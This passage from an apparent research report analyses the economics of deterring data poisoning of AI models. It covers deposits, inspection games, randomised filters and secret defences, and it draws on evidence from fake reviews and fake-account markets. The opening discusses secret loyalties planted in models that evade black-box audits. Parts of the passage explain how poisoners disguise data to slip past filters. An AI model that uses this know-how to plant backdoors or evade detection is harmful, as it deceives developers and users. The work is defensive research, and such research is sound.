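Forethought presents the plans as a rough research note and reports no experiments. It guesses that leading companies are currently at Plan C and that Plan A will more likely than not be in place by the time catastrophic poisoning is possible. It suggests that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's results count against this, at least for narrow loyalties, because their auditors found nothing unless they knew the principal. Forethought proposes testing its claims by having one team try to poison a model while another tries to detect the poisoning. The researchers would strengthen whichever side was losing and record what it needed to win.

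### Sanctions without attribution

All the sanctions discussed so far require investigators to find the attacker. A deposit avoids this, because the defender already holds the money and only has to decide which account to take it from.

Researchers have developed this idea mainly for federated learning, in which many parties train one shared model. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), participants chosen to propose or vote on changes to the model must first deposit a fixed sum. The system permanently removes those who can no longer afford the deposit. In *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025), participants whom the system judges malicious lose money and reputation, and the loss of reputation reduces their future earnings.

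*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) contains a formula much like the dF in the attacker's payoff. A participant who cheats on the data used to test his contribution has an expected loss of at least the probability of detection multiplied by the smallest share of his deposit that he can forfeit. The paper takes this probability to be at least one half, assuming that most checkers are honest. The formula covers cheating on the test and doesn't show that the checkers would recognise a backdoor.

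Other schemes also take deposits only for misconduct that is easier to prove than poisoning. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) takes 30% of the deposit for an invalid mathematical proof and 10% for failing to finish a round. A poisoner who follows the protocol would commit neither offence. In *DICE* (2026), the deposits come from validators, who check the work. Their money stays locked until they have completed a set number of further checks without being caught misbehaving. A similar delay would suit deposits meant to deter poisoning, because a backdoor may be discovered long after the attacker has submitted the data.

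The deposit has to be large enough to remove the attacker's expected profit, which means at least

[s(1−d)B − c]/d

Suppose that corrupting a small shared model is worth $1,000 to an attacker, an undetected attack succeeds half the time, the developer detects half of all attacks, and each attempt costs $10. To make the attack unprofitable, the deposit must be at least $480. If the system also wrongly accuses 1% of honest contributions, honest contributors lose an average of $4.80 per contribution. Users of the scheme in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* pay at most one cent per round, of which 70% goes to contributors. Without a subsidy, covering that loss would take nearly 700 paying users per contributor. If the developer detected 90% of attacks, a deposit of about $44 would be enough, and the average loss to honest contributors would fall to 44 cents.

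Many schemes reward good contributions instead of taking deposits. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, each contribution costs 2 units to make and earns 10 if it performs well on a private test. Honest participants profit as long as more than a fifth of their contributions pass. When half the participants flipped labels in a simple image task, the model was 96.7% accurate, compared with 43.5% under ordinary averaging.

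However, the simulated attackers kept attacking whether or not it was profitable, so this result shows that the test filtered out bad contributions, not that the incentives deterred anyone. The study also doesn't count what an attacker gains from corrupting the model. An attacker with a backdoor that didn't reduce accuracy would pass the test, collect his 10 units and still benefit from the backdoor.

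Deposits require an account whose owner has something to lose. A developer could hold back part of the payment to a data supplier, but nobody can demand a deposit from the author of a web page before a crawler collects the page. If an attacker hijacks an honest participant's account, the victim loses the deposit.

### The burden on honest contributors

Stolen resources also undermined proof-of-work schemes for email, an early attempt to deter abuse by requiring more computation. A sender's computer had to solve a puzzle before delivering each message. The delay was supposed to be negligible for ordinary people but prohibitive for spammers. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

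"Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work" calculates how long a computer should have to spend solving a puzzle before sending each email in order to deter spam. For spammers who buy their own computers and charge 0.1 cents per message, the highest price spammers had charged, the puzzle would need to take about 43 seconds to make spam unprofitable. That would limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, when the average machine sent about 60 legitimate ones. But spammers could also hijack other people's computers and solve the puzzles for free. If they controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting every machine to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds.

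That limit was only about four times the legitimate average. Records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider showed that 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. People also send email in bursts, so an hourly version of the limit would have affected 13% of customers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that such schemes need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest users do and what attackers can manage.

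Later proposals tried to impose computing work only on suspicious senders. Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) assigned hard puzzles to newcomers and known spammers, and easy ones to senders with a good record. In Liu's simulation, each spam message took about 349 seconds of computing and each legitimate message about 52. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* similarly proposed using existing filters to apply proof-of-work selectively to spam.

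Liu's result depends on a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email, figures based on vendors' claims. On Laurie and Clayton's estimates of email volume, that filter alone would reduce spam to about 2% of legitimate email, close to their target, so the puzzle adds little. Defenders against poisoning detect disguised attacks far less accurately. If a filter flags honest text as often as poison, targeted friction burdens honest contributors as often as it burdens the attacker.

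A similar calculation applies to public comment sections. Suppose websites add a check that takes one minute per comment. An attacker who needs the 6,300 comments estimated earlier would spend 105 hours on the checks, while someone who posts two honest comments a day would spend about 12 hours a year. The attacker would spend only about nine times as long, and he may be able to automate the check or use stolen accounts.

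Excluding suspicious contributors can also backfire. *PoCQ* (2026) defends federated learning by suspending or removing participants whose behaviour looks wrong. It reliably identified dishonest validators without removing any honest ones, because anyone could recompute their published votes. But the study also describes a case in which false alarms increased the attackers' share of influence. The attackers came to make up 4 of the 10 active participants instead of 4 of 20, partly because the system had suspended four honest ones.

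Controls inside a company create friction too. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their proposed measures would slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and that dividing filter teams could produce worse filters. But the email objection applies mainly to controls that rely on raising c, because they burden honest people as well. A second approval for dataset changes works mainly by raising d. If a company makes 1,000 changes a year and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours of staff time. If they raised an insider's chance of detection from 10% to 50%, and he faced the $500,000 sanction, his expected payoff in the worked example would fall from $399,000 to −$1,000. Honest employees would lose some time but would not face the sanction unless wrongly accused.

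## What do game models predict when both sides adapt?

So far this report has assumed that attackers respond to fixed defences, but developers adapt too. If attacks seem to have stopped, a company may stop paying people to read flagged documents, which makes poisoning worthwhile again. Game theory studies decisions where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The simplest model that fits is the inspection game, which researchers have applied to arms control, smuggling and tax audits.

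### The inspection game

Suppose a supplier delivers a batch of training data and the developer decides whether to inspect it. An inspection costs her k and always finds poison in time. She loses L if she doesn't inspect a poisoned batch. An attacker who poisons the batch gains B if she doesn't inspect it and loses F if she does. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

| | Attacker poisons the batch | Attacker does nothing |
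|---|---|---|
| Developer inspects | She loses k, he loses F | She loses k, he gets 0 |
| Developer does not inspect | She loses L, he gains B | Both get 0 |

As long as k is less than L, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If she always inspects, he stays away. Her inspections are then a waste of money, so she stops, he attacks, and she starts again. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, each acting at a rate that gives the other no reason to change. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. (A pure strategy is a fixed choice.)

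If she inspects with probability p, an attack is worth (1−p)B − pF to him on average. This is zero when

p = B/(B+F)

which is the break-even detection probability from the single-attacker model, for an attack that costs nothing and always works if undetected. If he attacks with probability q, leaving a batch uninspected costs her qL on average. This equals the cost of inspecting when

q = k/L

Suppose B and F are both 100, k is 10 and L is 200. (The worked figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The defender inspects half the batches and the attacker poisons 5% of them. If the sanction doubles to 200, she inspects only a third of the batches, and he still poisons 5%. If the sanction stays at 100 but an inspection costs 5 instead of 10, she still inspects half, but he poisons only 2.5%.

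A harsher sanction doesn't change the attack rate, which depends only on the developer's costs. Attacks settle at the rate at which an inspection saves the developer, on average, as much as it costs. Under a harsher sanction she inspects less, so the share of batches that are both poisoned and uninspected rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. Her average loss stays at 10 because the added losses from attacks cancel out what she saves on inspections.

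The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), using the example of police and speeding drivers. Police respond to speeding, whereas the weather doesn't respond to whether people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather.

Sanctions do sometimes deter attackers. Suppose an inspection finds poison only 40% of the time. Even if the developer inspects every batch, an attack is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average, so the attacker poisons every batch. If the sanction doubles to 200, an attacker facing a developer who always inspects loses 20 on average. Both sides then go back to mixing, and the attack rate falls from 100% to 12.5%. Doubling the sanction again would leave the rate at 12.5%. Raising the sanction can therefore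 reduce attacks a great deal if it becomes large enough for inspection to make them unprofitable, but raising it further has no effect.

The result may also depend on how people make their choices. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population, and argues that the paradox disappears when the population is finite.

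Attackers can also respond to harsher sanctions by hiding better. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (2016) recounts Malik's argument that higher fines make offenders spend more on avoiding detection, so replacing inspections with fines doesn't necessarily save money. A poisoner would spend more on disguising the data. Langlais added that if avoidance works best against heavy monitoring, reducing monitoring makes avoidance less effective, which partly offsets the problem.

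### Committing to inspect

The developer does better if she can commit to an inspection rate before the attacker decides. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first. Suppose she announces that she will inspect 51% of batches, chosen at random, and the attacker believes her. He would now lose 2 on average by attacking, so he does not attack. She spends 5.1 on inspections and loses nothing to poison, compared with an average loss of 10 before.

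Sanctions become useful again under commitment. If the sanction is 200, inspecting 34% of batches is enough, and her cost falls to 3.4.

The promise is hard to keep. Once the attacker stays away, every inspection finds nothing, and she saves 10 by skipping one. An attacker who expects her to skip inspections will return. She could make the promise credible by having an outside auditor choose the batches and publish how many were inspected, or by paying for the year's inspections in advance. An automatic filter that staff cannot easily switch off has a similar effect.

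Committing to a rate just above the break-even point is also risky, because the developer has to guess the attacker's benefit. If it is 200 rather than 100, an attack is worth 47 to him even when she inspects 51% of batches. He poisons every batch, and her average loss rises to about 103. Inspecting 70% would deter any attacker whose benefit is below about 233, and her average loss would then be only 7.

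### Choosing a filter at random

Several researchers have modelled poisoning as a game. In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ou and Samavi (2019) studied a filter that deletes any training example too far from the centre of its class. The attacker chooses how far from the centre to place the poison, and the defender chooses the filter's cutoff distance. Poison does more damage further from the centre. A tighter filter removes more poison but also more honest data. The game is zero-sum, so the defender's loss from deleting honest examples counts as a gain for the attacker.

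A fixed filter fails for much the same reason as a fixed inspection policy. The attacker places his poison just inside the filter's boundary, so the defender tightens the filter slightly and deletes it all. The attacker then moves his poison closer to the centre of the data. Eventually the poison is so close to the centre that it does no harm, and the defender is deleting legitimate data without any benefit. She loosens the filter, and the cycle starts again.

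Ou and Samavi claim in their abstract to prove that no equilibrium in pure strategies exists, but in the proposition they state only that one is "very unlikely". The exception is when the distance at which poison begins to do harm exactly equals the distance at which tightening the filter stops being worthwhile for the defender. They consider this too rare to matter in practice.

The proposed solution is for the defender to choose among several filters at random. Suppose the defender has a loose filter and a tight one, and poison just inside the loose filter's edge does three times as much damage as poison just inside the tight filter's edge. Poison at the tight edge survives both filters, while poison at the loose edge survives only the loose one. If the defender uses the loose filter a third of the time and the tight one otherwise, poison at either edge does the same damage on average,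 so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

The researchers tested this on 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. One version of the defence switched between two filters, removing 5.8% of the data about half the time and 15.7% the rest of the time, and the resulting spam classifier was 85.6% accurate. Choosing among three filters raised accuracy to 86.1%, and adding more made little difference. They report that both versions beat every fixed filter they tried. The gain from the third filter is only about seven of the 1,381 test emails, so it could easily be chance. They used experiments with fixed filters on the same dataset to estimate how much damage poison does at each distance, so other data might need a different mix.

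This kind of randomness limits damage but does not deter attackers. In Ou and Samavi's model, the attacker loses nothing by attacking or by being caught, so he always attacks and chooses only where to put the poison.

### Switching a defence on and off

Sagduyu and colleagues give their attacker a cost, which means that he may decide to stay away. In their game between a network of vehicles and a poisoner, the attacker chooses whether to attack and the defender chooses whether to run a defence that relabels or removes suspicious messages. An attack succeeds with probability r₀ if the defence is off and r₁ if it is on. The attack costs c and the defence costs g, both measured as a share of what a successful attack is worth. The outcome depends on how these figures compare:

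- If c is more than r₀, the attacker stays away and the defender leaves the defence off.
- If g is more than r₀ − r₁, the defence isn't worth running, and he attacks whenever c is below r₀.
- If c is less than r₁, he attacks even when the defence is on, and she runs it if it is worth the cost.
- If c is between r₁ and r₀ and the defence is worth its cost, both sides mix. He attacks with probability g/(r₀ − r₁), and she defends with probability (r₀ − c)/(r₀ − r₁).

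The researchers measured the success probabilities in experiments on a dataset of vehicle safety messages. They poisoned 10% of the harmless messages on each compromised vehicle and varied the number of compromised vehicles. Success rose sharply as more vehicles were compromised without the defence, but stayed low with it. The detector's accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed in either case, so an operator who checked only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

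The costs have no such basis, because Sagduyu and colleagues calculated the outcome across a range of possible values without estimating which are realistic. Their success probability is also the share of altered malicious messages that the detector accepts, not the chance that those messages achieve the attacker's goal.

Suppose that r₀ is 0.8, r₁ is 0.1, the attack costs 0.3 and the defence costs 0.07. The attacker attacks 10% of the time and the defender defends 71% of the time. If the attack cost rises to 0.5, the attacker still attacks 10% of the time, but the defender defends only 43% of the time. Execution cost therefore behaves like the sanction in the inspection game, and making the attack harder mostly saves the defender money.

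Attacks stop only when they cost more than 0.8, the success rate against an undefended network. A better defence can't lower that limit, but it does make attacks slightly less frequent when both sides are randomising their choices. Here, even a perfect defence would reduce the attack rate only from 10% to 8.75%.

These predictions assume that the defender switches her defence off some of the time. In this example, her average loss is 0.08. Leaving the defence on permanently would mean a loss of 0.07, and an attacker who knew it was on would stay away, because the attack cost is 0.3 and his chance of success would be only one in ten. A defence that runs by default can therefore deter an attacker who would still attack if it ran only when it seemed worthwhile.

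### Restraint over many rounds

Some systems collect data continuously, so the same attacker and collector meet repeatedly. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a collector who trims extreme values from each round of data and an attacker who can see where she trimmed last time. The attacker can play "soft" by submitting mildly false values or "hard" by submitting extreme ones. The collector can play soft by trimming little or hard by trimming a lot, which also removes honest data.

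In a single round, the attacker poisons heavily and the collector trims heavily, although both would do better if they showed restraint. The researchers compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. If the rounds continue with no known end, the collector can tolerate mild poisoning and threaten to trim heavily from then on if the attacker poisons more. The attacker then has future gains to lose. If both sides know which round is the last, the collector can't threaten later trimming in that round, so neither side shows restraint. Because the attacker expects heavy trimming in the last round whatever he does, he has no reason for restraint in the round before it either, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

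The threat also depends on whether the collector can recognise greed. Let m be the probability that she mistakes a greedy round for a mild one, and let v be how much the attacker values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. He shows restraint if it costs him less than a share

v(1−m)/(1−vm)

of his greedy gain per round. If v is 0.9 and she misses half of the greedy rounds, he will give up as much as 82% of that gain to keep the arrangement going. If she misses nine in ten, he will give up at most 47%. If she never notices, he always plays hard.

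Here the attacker fears losing future opportunities, so the collector doesn't need to identify him or take him to court. But she has to accept some poison in every round. That might be tolerable when she is estimating average taxi pick-up times, one of the test cases. It makes little sense for a backdoor, because the attacker may want only one successful attack, and a "mild" attack may do as much harm as a stronger one.

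In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier with poison equal to 40% of the data. Its accuracy was 96.8% on clean data and 95.5% with poison and no defence. Two fixed trimming rules lowered accuracy slightly, to 95.1% and 94.9%, while three adaptive rules raised it to between 95.6% and 96.1%. The dataset had only 600 examples, so these differences amount to a handful of cases.

More importantly, the simulated attackers followed response rules that the researchers had written for them, so the experiment shows the effect of restraint but doesn't test whether attackers would choose it. The researchers also simulated attackers who departed from the equilibrium and concluded that departing was a mistake. Yet the attacker they describe as greedy and short-sighted got the largest share of poison past the trimming, about 23%, compared with 14% to 18% for the one who kept to the equilibrium.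 The share that survives isn't the same as the damage it does, but these figures don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion.

### Games about deceiving finished models

The most developed economic games cover attacks on classifiers already in use, such as spam filters and fraud detectors, rather than poisoning. They are still useful here because they include false alarms, which the basic inspection game leaves out.

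Dritsoula and colleagues model a defender who sees someone's behaviour but doesn't know whether that person is an attacker or an ordinary user. They found that the defender should flag behaviour whose reward to an attacker exceeds a cut-off, and choose that cut-off at random. The attacker should concentrate on the most rewarding kinds of behaviour and, among these, keep the same proportions as ordinary users. If ordinary users do one thing ten times as often as another, so should the attacker. If he did it more often than that, flagging it would clearly be worthwhile, and if he did it less often, the harm from false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching him.

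The attacker therefore benefits when false alarms do the defender more harm. The defender raises her cut-offs to avoid false alarms, and the attacker is more aggressive while staying below them. If poisoning works the same way, a developer who can't tolerate losing good data will face bolder attacks.

Unlike in the inspection game, a heavier penalty for detection reduces attacks in this game, because the defender is assumed to gain whatever the attacker loses when detected. Dritsoula and colleagues justify this assumption for app stores, where a banned app's advertising space can go to an honest one. If the developer in the inspection game likewise collects the sanction, the attack rate becomes k/(L+F), which is 3.3% with a sanction of 100 and 2.5% with a sanction of 200. The developer then has a reason to keep inspecting when sanctions rise. Confiscated deposits would fit this version if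 the developer kept them, but prison sentences would not.

Samsinger and colleagues asked whether defending is worthwhile at all. Their defender can use an ordinary image classifier or one trained to resist altered images, which makes more mistakes on normal images. In one published case, this training reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. They concluded that she should not use the resistant model if the share of inputs an attacker can alter is at most

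A/(A+R)

where A is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and R is the accuracy gained on altered ones. Applied to published results for two defences, this gave limits of about 17% and 10%. They suggest that the real share may be as low as 1%, in which case she should leave the model undefended even if the attacker always attacks.

Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that their clustering method worked best with no trimming when at most 1% of the values were poison.

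The rule assumes that every mistake does equal harm. Suppose a defence loses 8 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 40 points on altered ones. The defence is worthwhile if more than 8/48, or about 17%, of inputs are altered. If a mistake on an altered input does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 8/408, or about 2%. A backdoor in a widely used model could do thousands of times as much harm as an ordinary error, so the 17% figure is not a reason to avoid screening for poison.

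Samsinger and colleagues also expect a rational adversary to attack whenever there is even a slight chance of success, because they think most such crimes go unpunished and attacks cost little compared with what they earn. They doubt that mixed equilibria matter much in practice, since a small change in one side's behaviour can make the other attack or defend either always or never.

Dritsoula and colleagues give a different reason to use mixed strategies, which is that the defender's equilibrium mix limits her average loss whatever the attacker does. This seems the better reason for a developer to randomise, because it doesn't require the attacker to be rational. The guarantee holds in their game, which is mathematically equivalent to a zero-sum game, but not in the inspection game, where a developer who inspects half her batches would lose far more than 10 on average to an attacker who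 poisoned them all.

### Hiding the defences

Economic models of attacks often leave out what the attacker knows. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier game to attackers with full, partial or no knowledge of the system. They tested three model designs, two training methods and variations of four attacks, which gave them 300 data points on accuracy, resistance to attack and both sides' computing costs. They then solved the game for a wide range of values for the remaining terms.

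They found that a rational attacker may use low-effort attacks that other researchers had dismissed as irrelevant. Some of these attacks apply a single alteration to many different images. In others, the attacker develops an alteration on a substitute model in only a few steps and hopes that it works on the target. A weak attack can be the best choice when it takes little enough effort. Developers who test only against the strongest known attack may therefore be preparing for one that few attackers would use. The same could be true of poisoning, although these experiments didn't test it.

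They also found that a rational defender would try to hide as much of her infrastructure as possible. For example, a developer might have three filters, each of which catches any poison designed to evade one of the others. An attacker who knows which filter she will use can always get past it. If she chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, she catches him two times out of three. That would deter an attacker who would gain as much from succeeding as he would lose from being caught, and it requires nothing beyond the three filters she already has.

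Dritsoula and colleagues worked through an example in which a network defender, who had been counting visits to a valuable server, also began to track how many of each user's connections failed. The second measure helped the defender a good deal while the attacker didn't know about it. Once the attacker found out and both sides had adjusted, the defender was still better off than with one measure, but only slightly. A developer who pays for a secret filter should therefore consider how much it will still help after attackers learn about it.

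Secrecy also makes the defences harder for outside researchers to test, so weaknesses may go unnoticed until an attacker finds them. If the developer hid the inspections altogether, she would lose the benefit of commitment. She should therefore publish how often she inspects and keep secret only which batches she will choose and what her staff look for.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The next table shows how the predicted attack rate changes with the inspection game's assumptions. The starting figures are again 100 for both the benefit and the sanction, 10 for an inspection and 200 for the developer's loss.

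| Version of the game | Attack rate at the start | After doubling the sanction | After halving the inspection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Developer collects the sanction | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Inspections catch 40% of poison | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Developer commits to enough inspections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sanctions affect attacks in some versions of the game but not in others. A lighter burden on the defender has a more consistent effect. Whenever both sides mix strategies, it makes attacks rarer, whether the burden is mainly staff time, the expense of running a defence, false alarms or lost accuracy. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, for example, the equilibrium share of altered inputs is the same A/(A+R), so halving the lost accuracy from 8 points to 4 would reduce it from 17% to 9%. The exception is an attacker who profits even when the defender does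 everything she can. A lighter burden on her doesn't change his decision, though a more accurate defence might.

If detection carries no sanction, many of these mechanisms stop working, because attacks that take few resources are then worthwhile unless the developer catches nearly all of them, as in the single-attacker model. The developer can still choose filters at random to limit the damage, as Ou and Samavi propose, but should expect the attacker to keep trying.

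None of the studies used real cases to estimate what an attacker gains or the penalty an attacker faces. Some measured how well attacks work or how much computing they need, but the researchers chose the other figures themselves or tried a range of values. The models are therefore better at predicting the direction of a change than the number of attacks.

They also assume that each side knows roughly how the other behaves. In the basic game, the developer finds poison in one batch out of forty. If she receives four batches a year, she finds poison once every ten years on average. She would be unlikely to notice if the attack rate doubled, and the attacker would learn almost as slowly how often she inspects.

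## Do people who plant false data do less of it when it costs more?

Game-theoretic models predict how attackers should respond to higher costs, but there are too few known poisoning attacks to test these predictions directly. The closest field evidence comes from fake reviews, ratings and accounts. Like a data poisoner, a hotel owner who posts invented reviews corrupts data that other people rely on. The owner is usually an outsider to the site that collects the data, and disguises the fake entries as honest ones. The site has to decide how much to inconvenience honest contributors in order to stop the fakes.

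Planting false ratings in a collaborative recommender is itself data poisoning. The recommender suggests products by finding customers with similar past ratings, so those ratings are its training data.

Fake reviews are a weaker analogy for the poisoning of language models. Someone who posts fake reviews can see within days whether the rating has gone up, while someone who poisons web pages gets much slower and poorer feedback. Each fake review also moves the average a little, whereas a backdoor may need a minimum number of documents to work at all. Most people who fake reviews want money, so we can learn little from their behaviour about how states or aggrieved employees would act.

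### Hotels and their neighbours

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Someone faking a review on Expedia had to pay for a room, and their credit card made them easier to identify. The requirement raised both the cost of faking a review and the risk of detection, so the study can't separate their effects.

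In October 2011, five-star reviews made up 31% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 44% on Expedia, even though hotels could more easily praise themselves on TripAdvisor. The two sites attract different travellers, so comparing their ratings directly would not reveal fake reviews.

Mayzlin and colleagues instead asked whether the difference between the sites changed when someone had more reason to cheat. For each of 2,931 hotels in US cities, they subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. They compared hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre to hotels without one. If TripAdvisor users are harder to please, that should affect both groups equally and cancel out. Fake reviews would also cancel out if they were equally common on both sites. A larger difference for hotels with a competitor nearby therefore suggests that competitors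 are posting fake reviews on TripAdvisor, the open site.

The researchers also compared types of owner. A fake review helps only one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel the owner has. When it emerged that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. In the researchers' model, the amount of faking is inversely proportional to the damage from exposure, so an owner who would suffer twice the damage fakes half as much.

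The table shows how the difference between the sites changed, in percentage points. The second and third rows are adjustments to the first.

| Circumstance | One- and two-star reviews | Five-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Another hotel within 0.5 km | +3.0 | no clear effect |
| A neighbour is independent | +1.7 | no clear effect |
| A neighbour's owner has several hotels | −2.5 | no clear effect |
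| The hotel itself is independent | no clear effect | +2.4 |
| The hotel's own owner has several hotels | no clear effect | −3.1 |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. On these estimates, a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. If the neighbour was a chain hotel with a large owner, the effect of having a neighbour was about 0.5 points instead of 3.0.

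The main doubt is that TripAdvisor users might genuinely like independent hotels more than Expedia users do, which would look the same as fake praise. The researchers adjusted for features such as a hotel's age, class and type of location, and this halved the estimated effects of a hotel's own type and ownership. Unobserved features might explain some of the rest. When the researchers also allowed for different tastes in hotel brands, the extra praise for independent hotels fell to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

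The results for neighbours are more convincing. Most guests wouldn't know that the owner of the hotel next door has only one property, so it is hard to see why this would make TripAdvisor users in particular dislike a hotel. The estimates barely changed when the researchers allowed for brands. The pattern was also similar when they replaced Expedia with another booking site, Orbitz, though some effects were smaller.

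The study can't show how many fake reviews a booking requirement prevents, because comparing hotels cancels out any faking that they all do equally. Expedia's data was cleaner, but the requirement may also have reduced the number of honest reviews, since the average hotel there had only 42. The requirement probably discourages attacks on rivals more than self-praise, because an owner who books his own empty room gets most of the money back, but to attack a rival he has to pay the rival for a room.

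### Restaurants with something to gain

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using those that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a proxy for fraud. According to a radio report on an early version of the study (KNBA, 2013), restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake praise, and those that faced more local competition were more likely to attack rivals. Chains, which gain little from Yelp, cheated less. Luca told the reporter that the pattern was not just the work of a few dishonest restaurants (WRKF, 2013).

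These results mostly concern the benefit B. They suggest that the same kind of business cheats more when it has more to gain, as the economic view requires, but they don't show what happens when the cost rises. Boston University's *Yelp Reviews* describes the study as finding that at least 16% of reviews are fake, but the proxy is imperfect because a filter can flag honest reviews and miss good fakes. If Yelp's filter is more likely to flag reviews by new users, and small restaurants attract more of those users, honest small restaurants would seem to have more fake reviews than they do.

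### Paying a customer to buy the product

Amazon marks a review as a "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there, and fake reviewers found a way to meet this requirement. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) reports that sellers recruited real customers in private Facebook groups. The customer bought the product at full price and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the money through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

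On an average day in the spring and early summer of 2019, He and colleagues found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each and hundreds of requests a day. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States with a history of good reviews, and encouraged them to write at length and add photographs. To hide the arrangement from Amazon's algorithms, sellers told reviewers to search for the product by keyword instead of sending them a link. The researchers point out that Mayzlin's method wouldn't work here, because the supposedly safe reviews are also fake.

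The purchase requirement still costs the seller something. In an invented example, a gadget sells for $25, Amazon keeps $5 of that, and the gadget costs $10 to make and ship. The seller receives $20 from Amazon, refunds $25 to the customer and loses a $10 gadget, so the review costs him $15. An ordinary sale earns him $10, so the review pays for itself if it brings in two more customers.

Buying fake reviews often seems to have been worth the money. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a later overview, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used Amazon's sudden purge of reviews in March 2020 to estimate how fake reviews affect sales. Sellers who happened to recruit reviewers just before or during the purge gained few or no reviews. Compared with them, the other sellers who recruited reviewers improved their sales rank (a product's position among Amazon's best sellers) by about 16%. The comparison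 shows how much fake reviews help sellers, but not whether the purge persuaded anyone to stop buying them.

Amazon usually acted much more slowly. It eventually deleted about a third of the reviews of products in the sample, but took more than 100 days on average. The increase in a product's average rating lasted only two to four weeks, so the seller had usually benefited long before the deletion. Most of these deletions therefore came too late to count towards the detection probability d.

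### The price of an account

Many sites ask contributors to open an account, and sellers supply fake ones in bulk. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. A summary by the RCMP, Canada's national police force, gives a typical price of $40 per thousand accounts. In active months, these merchants appeared to have registered 10% to 20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

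CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, add almost nothing to the price of an account because attackers can pay people to solve them. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues for a later study of Google accounts, gives a price of $0.70 per thousand puzzles. Phone verification, in which the site sends a code to the user's phone, made accounts 10 to 100 times as expensive. Basic email accounts sold for $5 to $8 per thousand, so this multiple implies roughly 5 to 80 cents per phone-verified account.

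Sellers then looked for cheaper phone numbers. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* analysed 4,695 accounts the researchers had bought and a random sample of 300,000 from Google. It found that sellers made heavy use of free internet phone services, which avoided the expense that phone verification was supposed to impose. A site that accepts free numbers still makes honest users go through the check, but attackers can pass it at little cost.

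Researchers at Cambridge now track the price of phone verification every day. Their index, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced in the journal *Science*, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
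|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo identification. They expect higher prices to reduce malicious activity, but the index records only prices and sellers' stocks, not the amount of manipulation. Prices can also rise because more people want fake accounts for manipulation. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, which the researchers attribute to demand from influence campaigns.

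A working account also costs more than the advertised price. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. A buyer using the worse provider would need nearly five attempts per account, on average. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms block many virtual numbers but struggle to tell a provider's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

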